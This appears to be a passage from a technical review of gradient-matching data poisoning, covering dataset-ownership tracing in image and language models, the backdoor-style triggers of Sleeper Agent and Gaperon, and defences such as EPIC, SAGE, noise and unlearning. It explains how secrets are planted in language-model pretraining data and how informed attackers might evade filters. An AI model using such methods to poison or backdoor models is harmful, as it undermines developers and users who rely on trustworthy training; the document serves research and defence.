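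Accuracy on ordinary images was 64.2% with and without the poisons. The secret label was the model's top prediction for only one key in ten, so the test works much better if the developer's service reveals the top ten classes. Blending the noise into the training images at 20% opacity was more visible and reached only 55%. Bouaziz and colleagues also tested for a trigger implanted by Sleeper Agent, but this didn't detect any of the models.

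Detection becomes much harder if the owner guesses the developer's training wrongly:

| Owner's surrogate and developer's model | Secret label in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Both DeiT-small, both with light augmentation | 100% |
| Both DeiT-small, both with heavy augmentation | 87.5% |
| Both DeiT-small, only the developer's augmentation heavy | 32.5% |
| Both DeiT-small, only the owner's augmentation heavy | 15% |
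| Different sizes of the same family, different augmentation | 10% to 62.5% |
| One ResNet and one DeiT, different augmentation | 7.5% to 12.5% |

The last row, which Bouaziz and colleagues count as evidence of robustness, amounts to about one match in ten keys. Nearly one in ten models trained without the tagged data would also achieve this. In several of these tests, every victim model matched exactly one key. It may have been the same key each time, which a lucky choice of label could explain.

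The method did better when the developer changed the data. In one test, the owner had only half the ImageNet classes and the developer trained on all the classes, and 62.5% of the keys matched. When the developer also dropped 20% of the owner's images, 72.5% matched.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested three methods for detecting the altered images, and none did much better than random guessing. A clustering method did worse than random because it looked for isolated images, while many poisons lay close together. A patient developer could therefore look for poisons by inspecting whole clusters by hand. *Targeted Data Poisoning for Black-Box Audio Datasets Ownership Verification* (2025) adapts Data Taggants to sound recordings, altering 1% of the dataset.

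### Why text cannot be nudged like pixels

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to language models. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) published a revised version with additional experiments at ICLR 2026.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict each token of a large text collection from the tokens before it. For a language model, the secret input is a prompt of 256 random tokens, and the secret answer is a response of one, five or ten random tokens. The owner looks for texts whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient that would teach the model to complete the prompt with the response.

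With images, the attacker can raise a pixel from 120 to 121 and see whether the alignment improves. Tokens have numbers too, but tokens 120 and 121 may be unrelated words, with nothing halfway between them. The owner also can't try every text, because a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens allows about 10¹²⁰¹ texts of 256 tokens.

The way around this uses the model's first layer, which replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. A weighted average of embeddings corresponds to no real text, but the rest of the model can process it. For each position in a poison, the owner therefore stores an adjustable score ψ for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into weights:

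$$\pi_v = \frac{\exp\big((\psi_v+g_v)/T\big)}{\sum_{w}\exp\big((\psi_w+g_w)/T\big)}, \qquad g_v = -\ln(-\ln u_v)$$

This is the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation. Each u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature T controls how evenly the weights are spread. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to the token with the highest sum of score and noise. The noise is distributed so that each token has the highest sum with exactly the probability that a softmax of the scores would give it. The optimisation therefore works with blends that resemble random draws of real tokens.

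Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the noise is 0.1, 1.4 and −0.3. The sums are 2.1, 2.4 and −0.3, so the second token has the highest. At a temperature of 0.6, which Bouaziz and colleagues used, the weights are 37%, 62% and 1%. At a temperature of 0.1, they are 5%, 95% and practically zero.

The weights change smoothly with the scores, so the owner can differentiate the alignment with respect to the scores and improve them, here with 200 steps of signed Adam. The owner then draws one real token for each position and inserts the resulting text into the dataset. Drawing single tokens can reduce the alignment, because the owner optimised blends of tokens but the victim trains on single ones.

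### Fragments of the secret in the poisons

Bouaziz and colleagues' published example does not match their statement that the secret shares no sequence of tokens with the poisons. The secret ends with "PA fulfil evolvedHop Walter", which appears to be the five-token response. The poisons repeatedly contain "PA fulfil evolved" and "evolvedHop Walter", and one contains the whole response with one extra word piece in the middle.

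In a language model, the next token acts as the label, and examples with the same label tend to have similar gradients. The optimisation therefore fills the poisons with tokens from the response. The complete secret does not appear in the data, so a filter that blocks only long copied passages would miss it. A filter for runs of three tokens could catch parts of the response. The statistical test remains valid because a model trained without the dataset has not been exposed to the random response.

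### Chance matches with a vocabulary of 49,136

OpenAI's interface, for example, can show the 20 most probable tokens at each position, so Bouaziz and colleagues use the top 20 for their test. A random secret token is among them by chance with probability

$$q = \frac{20}{49{,}136} \approx 0.0004$$

For a response of five tokens, the chance of at least one match is 0.2%, of at least three 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and of all five 10⁻¹⁷. An owner who plants four such secrets can test 20 tokens:

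| Matches among 20 tokens | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 17 | 3 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |
| 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁸ |

A p-value can therefore be tiny even if the model has learned only a small part of the secret. A model with five matches misses three quarters of the tokens, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the matches.

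### Results on models trained from scratch

Bouaziz and colleagues trained language models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights. They trained the surrogates on at least 20 billion tokens of clean text. The victims started from new random weights and were trained on 5 billion tokens, or 10 billion for the largest model. In the main experiments, they used 64 poison texts of 256 tokens each for every secret, and inserted them repeatedly until poisons made up 0.003% of the training tokens.

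For the largest model, with four secrets of five tokens each, the p-value was 10⁻⁵⁵, about what 17 matches out of 20 would give. The table compares this with other ways of detecting the same kind of random secrets:

| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pairs of prompt and response tokens in random text | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| Min-K% Prob | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Z-score canary | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Gradient matching | 1 × 10⁻⁵⁵ |

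Min-K% Prob checks whether the least likely tokens in the suspected training text have higher probabilities under the model than those in unpublished text. The Z-score method checks whether the model's loss on a secret is unusually low, assuming that such losses follow a normal distribution. Both need the probabilities of all tokens, which commercial services rarely reveal. On 1,000 ordinary training samples they gave p-values of 0.02 and 0.87, which is weak evidence for an owner who has planted nothing in the dataset.

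These p-values come from different tests, so they do not measure how well each method implants a secret. The pairs are a fairer comparison, because the owner inserts them as poisons and applies the same binomial test. This comparison shows that gradient matching does more than link single tokens of the prompt and response. Inserting the complete secret into the data was the most effective method, but also the easiest to block.

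The poisons hardly affected the models' other abilities. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the clean 1.4-billion-parameter model answered 64.4% correctly and the poisoned versions between 63.5% and 64.4%. On the other benchmarks, the poisoned models sometimes scored higher than the clean one and sometimes lower. On MMLU, which has four answer choices per question, all the models scored about 25%, no better than guessing, so it would not have revealed any damage.

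### Unknown models and tokenizers

The 2025 version assumed that the owner knows the developer's architecture and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues tested surrogates and victims of different sizes, using four secrets with one-token responses. For a victim with 135 million weights and the top ten predictions, surrogates of 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights gave p-values of 8 × 10⁻⁴, 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻¹¹. They conclude that larger surrogates make better poisons. But these p-values are exactly what one, two and three matches out of four would give, which would mean that each increase in surrogate size added only one matching token.

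The 2026 version also includes tests on 360-million-parameter models trained with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3, on poisons made for a different tokenizer. On average over two training runs and five secrets, 59% of the secret tokens were among the top 20. The owner can therefore plant a secret without knowing the tokenizer, but can no longer compute an exact p-value. The response's tokens are chosen at random from the owner's vocabulary, and when another tokenizer splits the same text, the resulting tokens are no longer independent and equally likely.

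All the victim models were transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, but they were very small. Developers now train on trillions of tokens, and if the poisons always had to make up 0.003% of the data, an owner would need 30 million poisoned tokens for every trillion. Bouaziz and colleagues suspect that the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share of the data. They doubled the training data of the 360-million model twice while keeping the number of poisoned tokens the same. The share of matches stayed at 25% after the first doubling and fell to 20% after the second.

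This agrees with a result cited in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), that a small number of documents can poison a model regardless of the size of the model or its dataset. However, a fourfold increase is small compared with the gap to commercial training runs. The 25% also conflicts with another table in *Winter Soldier*, which lists 80% for the same model size, response length, amount of data and share of poisons. The two results may differ because they used different secrets, which would mean that success varies as much between secrets as between target images.

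*Gaperon* (2025) provides evidence from a larger scale. Its developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data of their language models, which made the models switch from English to French or German. The triggers worked at a high rate even though the poisons were spread over trillions of tokens. But these poisons explicitly contained both the trigger and the desired behaviour, which is easier to learn than a secret the model has to infer from matched gradients.

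### Filtering the poison texts

Nothing in the text optimisation keeps the poisons readable, whereas image poisons have to look like ordinary photographs. One text poison begins "In leveledbecca, firewood" and continues in the same way. Bouaziz and colleagues ran a publicly available quality classifier on their poisons, and it rated every one as low quality.

They also propose filtering by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. They report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poisons, which would mean that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8.6 equally likely tokens. That is surprisingly low for such garbled text, so the figure may be the natural logarithm of the perplexity, which would then be about 5,400. They give no figure for ordinary text, so it is unclear how much good text the filter would also remove.

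Developers commonly filter web text before training, but Bouaziz and colleagues inserted their poisons into a collection that others had already filtered. They rely on the amount of data to hide the poisons, but an automatic filter checks every document. Removing duplicates could also weaken the method. With a single secret, the 64 texts contain about 16,000 tokens, so reaching 0.003% of 5 billion tokens takes about nine copies of each. One copy of each would make up about 0.0003%, which is below the 0.001% that Bouaziz and colleagues describe as the lowest effective share.

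*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduces a way to measure whether text injected into web pages survives crawling, extraction and filtering to reach the training set. An owner who publishes a finished dataset avoids the crawling stage, but the developer can still filter the data. In either case, the owner has to plant the poisons before publication, so this kind of tracing can't protect datasets that are already public.

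### Survival through further training

Developers usually train a pretrained model further before releasing it, which might erase the secret. For the 2026 version, Bouaziz and colleagues trained poisoned models on another billion tokens of clean text. The share of secret tokens in the top 20 stayed the same, at 20% for the smallest model, 80% for the middle one and 100% for the largest. All three are multiples of 20%, as they would be if the test used a single five-token response, so the measurement may have been too coarse to show a moderate loss.

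The additional text also came from the same kind of collection as the pretraining data. Released assistants go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and refuse some requests, and may change their answers more than this additional text did. Bouaziz and colleagues leave testing the effect of post-training to future work. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) did include post-training, and three of its four attacks still had a measurable effect when poisons made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. An attack that made the model useless on command persisted at 0.001%. Like the *Gaperon* triggers, these poisons contained direct examples of the intended behaviour, so a secret planted through gradient matching may be less durable.

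## Defences tested against gradient-matching poisons

The operator of a luggage-screening network cannot tell from validation accuracy whether someone has poisoned the training data, and does not know which bag the attacker wants to get through. A defence that acts before or during training therefore has to work without a known target. It also has to keep the network accurate, since most training sets contain no poisons.

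How well a defence does depends on what the attacker knows. Poisons made for an undefended victim can fail after a small change to the training routine, as they did when the victim augmented its images but the attacker did not. Researchers have tested noisy gradients, training on fresh poisons and adversarial training against attackers who knew about the defence and accounted for it when computing the poisons. The tests of filters, EPIC and SAGE described here used poisons that did not account for the defence, so the results may overstate how well these defences work.

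### Filtering out unusual images

A filter looks for training images that differ from the rest of their class, usually by comparing their features, and removes them before the final training run. Geiping and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 in six runs, with a budget of 4% and a perturbation bound of 16:

| Strength of the filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed | Poisons removed by random choice |
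|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 248 | 252 | 200 |
| 20% | 467 | 533 | 400 |

The removed images total 500 and 1,000, or 10% and 20% of one class. At a 4% budget, 2,000 of the 5,000 images in the adversarial class are poisons, so removing 500 of that class at random would catch about 200 poisons. The filter removes 248, which is more than chance would explain, but it leaves 1,752 poisons, or 3.5% of the training set. A 1% budget is enough for a success rate of about 90%.

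Poisons made by feature collision are easier to find, because the attacker pulls their features away from their own class and towards the target. Gradient matching does not need this shift, because it can spread a small effect over many layers and images. In the two-feature example, the poison's alignment became positive although the poison hardly moved closer to the target. Geiping and colleagues measured how far each image's features lay from the centre of its class and from the target, and found the same distribution for poisons and clean images.

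Poisons are hard to filter out when they make up 40% of the images in a class, because they help determine what looks normal. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) tested three filters at a poison budget of 1%. Deep k-NN removes an image if its label differs from those of most of its nearest neighbours in feature space. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and removes the images furthest along it. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and removes the smaller one.

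Deep k-NN made almost no difference, as expected if the poisons lie among clean images with the same label. The other two filters reduced poison success from 45% to 10% and 11% when the victims trained for 200 epochs. Outlier filters can therefore do much better than random guessing.

An attacker who knows the defence could probably do better against it. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* that an attacker can add any anomaly score to the attack's objective and make poisons that score as normal.

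### Noise in the gradients

Differentially private training limits how much any one training image can influence the network. At each step, the victim shortens any image's gradient that exceeds a fixed length (clipping), averages the gradients and adds random noise. If the poisons' contribution is small compared with the noise, the slight bias that gradient matching relies on has less effect.

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping and colleagues tested a simplified version of differentially private SGD on ResNet-18, with a poison budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16. They kept the gradient clipping length at 1 and increased the noise. The noise needed to push poison success below 15% also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by more than 20 percentage points. An attacker who anticipates the noise regains some success by adding similar noise while computing the poisons.

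The size of the noise helps to explain the loss of accuracy. In their later comparison, Geiping and colleagues used noise levels from 0.0001 to 0.01. If these are standard deviations for each weight, the strongest noise in a network with 11 million weights has a length of about

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 33$$

while the clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. The noise is random and partly cancels out over thousands of steps, but the network still learns much less from each step.

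Both tests clipped the average gradient of each mini-batch instead of each image's gradient, so they carry no formal privacy guarantee. If one image in a mini-batch of 128 has a gradient of length 100 and the other gradients cancel out, the average has a length of 0.78. This is below the limit of 1, so clipping leaves it unchanged and that image determines the whole step. Clipping each image's gradient to a length of 1 would limit that image's contribution to 1/128, or about 0.008.

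Even a formal guarantee would weaken quickly as the number of poisons grows. In its simplest form, the guarantee limits how much changing one image can raise the probability of any outcome. If that limit is 1%, the limit for changing 500 images is a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145.

### Training on freshly made poisons

Geiping and colleagues took an idea from adversarial training, a defence against evasion attacks. In adversarial training, the victim alters each training image so as to raise the network's loss, then trains on the altered image with its correct label. Their version makes poisons instead. At every training step, the victim:

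1. Splits the mini-batch at random into images to be poisoned and images that serve as targets. In the main setting, each image has a 75% chance of being in the first group.
2. Gives all the targets the same adversarial class, namely the most common label in the first group.
3. Runs five steps of gradient matching on the first group, using the network's current weights.
4. Trains on both groups with their correct labels.

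The victim therefore trains the network to classify the targets correctly while also training it on images designed to make it misclassify them. The victim does not need to know the attacker's real target or have any verified clean data. The victim uses only five optimisation steps, compared with the attacker's 250, but can compute the poisons on the network being trained, whereas the attacker has to rely on a surrogate.

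With a budget of 1% and a bound of 16, the defence reduced poison success on ResNet-18 from 90% to 0% in 20 trials, each with a different target. The attacker in this test knew the defence and had trained the surrogate with it, using the same settings. Geiping and colleagues also let the attacker include the defence's fresh perturbations in the optimisation, but this weakened the attack.

Twenty trials are too few to show that the attack never works, because an attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail in all twenty about 5% of the time. The targets were also chosen at random, so the test gives little information about the most vulnerable ones. Some attacks succeeded at larger budgets, but the defence still lowered poison success at a budget of 10%, when every image in the adversarial class was a poison.

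Accuracy fell from 92.01% to 88.32%, and training time rose 16-fold, from 16 minutes to 4 hours and 14 minutes. Five optimisation steps on three quarters of the images, doubled for the second differentiation, take as much computation as 7.5 ordinary training steps. Computing the targets' gradient and taking the training step itself bring the total to almost nine. Other overhead probably accounts for the rest of the increase.

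The defence also worked against attacks not used in training. Training on gradient-matching poisons reduced MetaPoison's success rate from 69.5% to 10% and, in fine-tuning, Bullseye Polytope's from 80% to 8.3%. Feature plots suggest a reason. The defended network assigned poisons close to the target to the target's true class, despite their labels. In an undefended network, the target moved into the poisons' class instead.

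### Strong augmentation and adversarial training

Some strong augmentations are simple versions of the same defence. The method becomes Mixup if the practice attack blends a faint copy of the target into each poison, and Cutout if it covers part of the image with a grey patch. Both take much less compute than gradient matching because the victim does not have to optimise the poisons.

Augmentations such as Mixup and CutMix are better suited to cruder attacks than to gradient matching. In the SAPA experiments, gradient matching still succeeded in more than half of cases when the victims used Mixup. An attacker who knows which augmentation the victim uses can train the surrogate with it too, as Geiping and colleagues did when they tested CutMix.

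Ordinary adversarial training also gives some protection against poisoning. A network that gives the same answer for every small change to an image offers the attacker less to exploit. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x+\Delta,\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where the victim chooses the bound ε. A larger bound protects against larger perturbations but costs more accuracy. In a test against Bullseye Polytope in which the victim retrained only the last layer, accuracy fell from 92.0% without a defence to 77.8% at a bound of 8 and 59.0% at a bound of 16. Geiping and colleagues also tested the method against gradient matching on networks trained from scratch, where it cost more accuracy for the protection it gave than training on fresh poisons did.

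Geiping and colleagues found that an informed attacker can overcome adversarial training by adding adversarial noise to the images while optimising the poisons. This helped only if the victim's bound was smaller than the attacker's, so choosing a small bound to preserve accuracy makes the victim more vulnerable.

### Effective and ineffective poisons

The defences so far treat all poisons alike. Yang and colleagues argue that most poisons contribute little to the attack. They call a group of poisons effective if the attack works with that group alone and fails without it. After trying different combinations, they concluded that only about 40 of 500 gradient-matching poisons (8%) were effective when the victim trained from scratch. About 90% of Bullseye Polytope's poisons were effective when the victim retrained only the last layer.

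Their explanation is that the perturbation bound limits how far the attacker can change the direction of an image's gradient. If the loss changes smoothly around an image, the gradient is nearly the same everywhere within the bound, and the attacker can improve the alignment only slightly. Around other images the loss changes sharply, so a small perturbation can change the gradient's direction much more. Training from scratch involves the gradient of millions of weights, which is hard to match with small perturbations. The last layer has far fewer weights, so the attacker can make more images match.

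The 8% is a rough figure, because nobody can test every combination of 500 images and whether a particular group succeeds may depend on the seed. It also appears to come from a single set of poisons, so other targets could have more or fewer effective poisons.

Yang and colleagues tried dropping the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, but this removed many clean images and missed effective poisons. During training, an effective poison may lie among images of its own class, among images of the target's class, or near the boundary between the two.

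The effective poisons all have isolated gradients. In the experiments, these gradients became more similar to the adversarial gradient as training went on, but stayed very different from each other. This can happen when alignment is moderate. If two gradients each have a cosine of 0.3 with the adversarial gradient and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The ineffective poisons stayed closer to the other images of their class and formed larger groups.

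### Dropping isolated images

Yang and colleagues turned this observation into a defence called EPIC (Effective Poison Identification). The victim first trains normally for a few epochs. Then, at regular intervals, it chooses a set S of representative images in each class, called medoids, that keeps the total distance from every image to its nearest medoid as small as possible:

$$\min_{|S|\le k}\;\sum_i \;\min_{j\in S}\;\|g_i-g_j\|$$

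Here g is an image's gradient, and k is the number of medoids. The victim assigns every image to its nearest medoid, then drops each medoid that has no other image assigned to it.

For example, suppose four images have gradients of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5, and k is 2. The best medoids are 0.1 and 5, with a total distance of 0.2. The images at 0 and 0.2 join the medoid at 0.1. The image at 5 is alone in its cluster, so the victim drops it.

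Finding the best medoids exactly would take too long for a real dataset, so EPIC adds them one at a time, each time choosing the image that reduces the total distance most. It also replaces the full gradient with the gradient at the input to the last layer, which is much shorter and takes little more computation than the loss. The victim can set the number of medoids to 10%, 20% or 30% of the dataset size. With more medoids, more images are isolated, so EPIC removes more poisons but also more clean images.

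A theorem in the paper bounds how much dropping images can slow the decrease in training loss, provided that dropping them changes the overall gradient only a little. It gives no bound on poison success.

Yang and colleagues compared EPIC with other defences on the 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets that Geiping and colleagues had made for the benchmark, with a budget of 1% and a bound of 8. The victims were ResNet-18 networks. The table gives poison success, accuracy and time for two training lengths:

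| Defence | 40 epochs | 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25%, 92.5%, 15 min | 45%, 95.0%, 78 min |
| Deep k-NN | 21%, 91.9%, 145 min | – |
| Spectral signatures | 17%, 90.1%, 40 min | 10%, 93.0%, 202 min |
| Activation clustering | 9%, 84.2%, 31 min | 11%, 90.9%, 153 min |
| Noisy gradients | 2%, 70.3%, 16 min | 2%, 80.7%, 83 min |
| Fresh poisons, 25% of images | 4%, 91.5%, 113 min | – |
| Fresh poisons, 50% of images | 1%, 90.7%, 122 min | – |
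| Fresh poisons, 75% of images | 0%, 88.0%, 146 min | – |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.7%, 90.9%, 22 min | 2.3%, 92.5%, 110 min |
| EPIC, 20% medoids | 1.3%, 89.0%, 19 min | 1.0%, 89.7%, 95 min |
| EPIC, 30% medoids | 1.0%, 87.0%, 17 min | 0.7%, 87.1%, 88 min |

With 100 datasets, attack success rates of 0% to 4% are too close to rank EPIC against training on fresh poisons. EPIC and the two milder versions of fresh poisoning reached similar accuracy and differ mainly in time. EPIC took 22 minutes and the other two about two hours, because EPIC adds little computation and its epochs get shorter once it has dropped some images. Noisy gradients protected just as well but lowered accuracy by far the most, although longer training reduced the drop from 22 to 14 points.

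The same poisoned datasets were almost twice as successful against undefended victims after 200 epochs as after 40. A defence that works in a short training run may therefore be weaker in a long one. EPIC still worked at 200 epochs, but Yang and colleagues left training on fresh poisons out of the longer test because it was too slow.

A second comparison used a bound of 16, with 20 datasets and 40 epochs. Without a defence, poison success was 90%. EPIC reduced it to 10% with 10% medoids and to 0% with 20%, at accuracies of 91.2% and 89.1%. Training on fresh poisons left 35%, 10% and 0%, depending on how many images the victim poisoned, with accuracies of 91.2%, 90.6% and 88.0%. The mildest version was therefore much less effective than it had seemed at a bound of 8. (The accuracy of the strongest version is exactly 87.97% in both comparisons, so one of the figures may be a copy.)

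EPIC also reduced the success rate of Sleeper Agent's hidden triggers from 78.5% to 11.6%, but accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.3%. This test used 20 datasets and a bound of 16.

Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but their main comparison uses published poisons that nobody had adapted to EPIC. It also doesn't measure how the other defences in the table perform against informed attackers. To get past EPIC, an attacker would have to make effective poisons whose gradients stay close together during training, so that none is isolated. Yang and colleagues expect this to require too much computation and to weaken the attack. They leave open whether an attacker could do this by choosing suitable images to alter.

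### Starting from a few verified examples

*SAGE*, from 2026, assumes instead that an expert has already confirmed a few images as poisoned or clean. On CIFAR-10, the defender has 22 such images: two clean ones from each class and two poisons from the adversarial class. These are too few to train an ordinary poison detector, so SAGE compares every other training image with the 22 directly.

The comparison uses a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100, which places images with the same label close together. SAGE then estimates the probability that image i is a poison:

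$$\hat p_i = \frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, v_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the features of image i and verified image j, and vⱼ is 1 if the verified image is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The number τ determines how much more weight the most similar images receive. SAGE removes an image if the estimate is at least 0.5.

There are ten times as many clean examples as poisons, so an image has to resemble the poisons noticeably more than the clean examples. If it is equally similar to all 20 clean images, its similarity to the two poisons must be higher by at least ln(10)/τ. The paper lists τ as about 13 in one test of its settings and 3.5 in another, so the required difference is 0.18 or 0.66.

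The paper compares SAGE with other defences on ResNet-18 victims trained for 200 epochs, using 500 poisons and 20 trials per setting. One of them, Meta-Sift, ranks the training images by how likely they are to be clean, and in this test it removed the 1,000 lowest-ranked. At a bound of 16, the results were:

| Defence | Images removed | Poisons among them | Poison success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
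| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE found almost all the poisons while removing fewer than 1% of the clean images. Results at bounds of 8 and 22 were similar: SAGE found at least 480 poisons, and poison success was at most 5%. Training the feature extractor took half an hour, and applying the filter took another four minutes. The defender can reuse the extractor for other datasets.

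Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poisons in place, yet poison success fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy also fell by almost five points, although the filter had removed fewer than one in 200 training images. Removing so few images is unlikely to have caused either change. The defended victims may have trained under different settings from the undefended ones, which could have weakened the attack and lowered accuracy for every defence. Training another set of victims after removing the same number of random images would show how much the filters contributed.

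The test also provides an independent check of EPIC, which removed 40% of the training set but only 12% of the poisons. Random removal would have taken about 40% of the poisons. This fits the claim that ineffective poisons lie in groups that EPIC keeps, and that the attack depends on a small number of isolated ones. But the test does not identify the effective poisons, so it cannot confirm that EPIC removed them. EPIC also removed more clean images than Yang and colleagues' description of it suggests.

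The luggage operator's greatest difficulty with SAGE would be finding two confirmed poisons. At a poison budget of 1%, an expert who recognised every poison would have to inspect about 200 random images to find two. *SAGE* cites a Meta-Sift experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons that keep their correct labels. At that rate, annotators would have to inspect more than 1,400 images to find two, and they would mistake some poisons for clean images.

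SAGE also performed worse when the clean examples were drawn at random instead of evenly from all classes. It needed about five verified poisons to find as many of the remaining poisons, and it removed roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. The paper does not test the effect of mistakenly verifying a poison as clean.

It also does not test attackers who know about the defence. Such an attacker would not know which images the expert will verify, but could make the poisons less similar to one another, so that two known poisons would reveal little about the rest. This might also weaken the attack, and the experiments do not show by how much.

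### Noise in the images

The victim can also add noise to the images instead of the gradients. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022, *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*) start from the same explanation as EPIC, that an effective poison lies in a small region where the loss changes sharply. Moving the image slightly out of that region changes its gradient and can make the poison ineffective. It is difficult to do this without making the clean images less useful.

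Their defence, FRIENDS, looks for the largest change to each image that leaves the network's predictions nearly the same. After about five epochs of ordinary training, the victim computes a noise pattern n for every image x:

$$n = \arg\min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\zeta}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(F(x+n)\,\|\,F(x)\big)-\lambda\|n\|$$

The first term measures how much the predicted probabilities change, and the second rewards larger noise. The weight λ sets the balance between them, and ζ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. In practice, the noise reaches its maximum in parts of the image where the network is insensitive to changes and stays near zero elsewhere.

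If the victim computes the noise too early, the network has not yet learned which changes are harmless, but if the victim waits too long, the poisons may already have taken effect. Once computed, the noise pattern for each image stays fixed, and the victim can reuse it to train a network with a different architecture.

The fixed noise barely changes the sensitive parts of the image, where a poison's perturbation may lie, so the victim also adds a little new random noise each time it uses an image. Liu and colleagues report that the combination makes gradient matching and Sleeper Agent ineffective with only a slight loss of accuracy.

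They also argue that an informed attacker could not prepare for the random noise because there are too many possible patterns. But instead of considering every pattern, an attacker could draw a new one at each optimisation step, which would favour perturbations that work on average. Gradient matching copes with random crops and mirroring in the same way. Independent noise on every pixel may be harder to prepare for than a shift of the whole picture, but the number of patterns alone is not enough to establish this.

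### What a certificate covers

All these results are experimental, so a better attack could overturn them. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change the model's prediction, even if the attacker knows the defence.

One way to obtain a certificate is randomised smoothing. The defender adds random noise to the whole training set, trains a network, and repeats this many times with new noise. The networks then vote on the target. If the correct class wins with probability p, which must be above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ for every pixel value, the vote stays correct for any change to the training set whose total Euclidean length is below

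$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The guarantee holds whatever the training program does with the noisy pictures. The defender can therefore clean them before training with a diffusion model, the approach in *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*, so that the networks do not have to learn from the noise.

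The limit is small compared with the changes that gradient matching makes. Suppose σ is 64 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the defender trains 1,000 networks, all of which classify the target correctly. With 95% confidence, p is then at least 0.997, which gives a total length of 176. An attacker who changes each of the 3,072 pixel values in 500 CIFAR-10 images by 16 produces a total length of

$$16 \times \sqrt{500 \times 3{,}072} \approx 19{,}800$$

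or more than 100 times the limit. A length of 176 would allow a change of about 3 to every pixel value if the attacker altered only one image. Spread evenly over 500 images, it would allow a change of only 0.14, less than the smallest step between two stored pixel values.

The certificate doesn't cover larger perturbations, though the defence may still stop them in practice because the noise and the cleaning can destroy the pattern a poison depends on. The certificate also applies only to the vote of all the networks. Training the 1,000 networks in this example would take 500 GPU-hours, at half an hour per network.

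## Removing poisons after training

An operator may learn of an attack only after the network is in service, for instance when a data supplier reports a break-in or a dangerous bag gets past the scanner. It is then too late to filter the data before training, so the operator has to repair a network that has already learned from the poisons.

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. The exact method is to delete those data and retrain from new random weights. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld note in *Hard to Forget* that this removes the data's influence completely but takes a lot of computation. Retraining is the better choice for a small network such as a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but it takes much more computation on ImageNet and far more still for large commercial models. Researchers have therefore developed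 approximate methods that adjust the existing weights with a fraction of the computation, but these usually don't guarantee that the data's influence is gone.

### Eight methods against gradient-matching poisons

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight approximate unlearning methods. They used gradient matching to poison 1.5% of CIFAR-10 (750 images), with a perturbation bound of 16, and trained ResNet-18 networks on the dataset for 100 epochs. Each method then received the complete list of poisons, which an operator would rarely have, and could use up to 10% of the original computation, or ten epochs.

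| Method | What it does | Effect on the poisons |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Continues training on the remaining images | Little or none |
| Noisy gradient descent | Does the same with random noise in each step | Incomplete |
| CFk | Continues training only the last three layers | Little or none |
| EUk | Resets the last three layers and retrains them | Little or none |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the poisons | Partial, with a large loss of accuracy |
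| NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the poisons and lowers it on the other images | Far from complete |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy that agrees with the old network on clean images and disagrees on poisons | None |
| SSD | Shrinks weights that matter much more for the poisons than for the other images | Incomplete |

No method matched retraining in both accuracy and removal of the poisons. Gradient ascent came closest to removing them, but accuracy on ordinary images always fell by well over 10%. A likely reason is that a poison still looks like a correctly labelled picture of its class, so raising the loss on 750 pictures of dogs also makes the network worse at recognising dogs.

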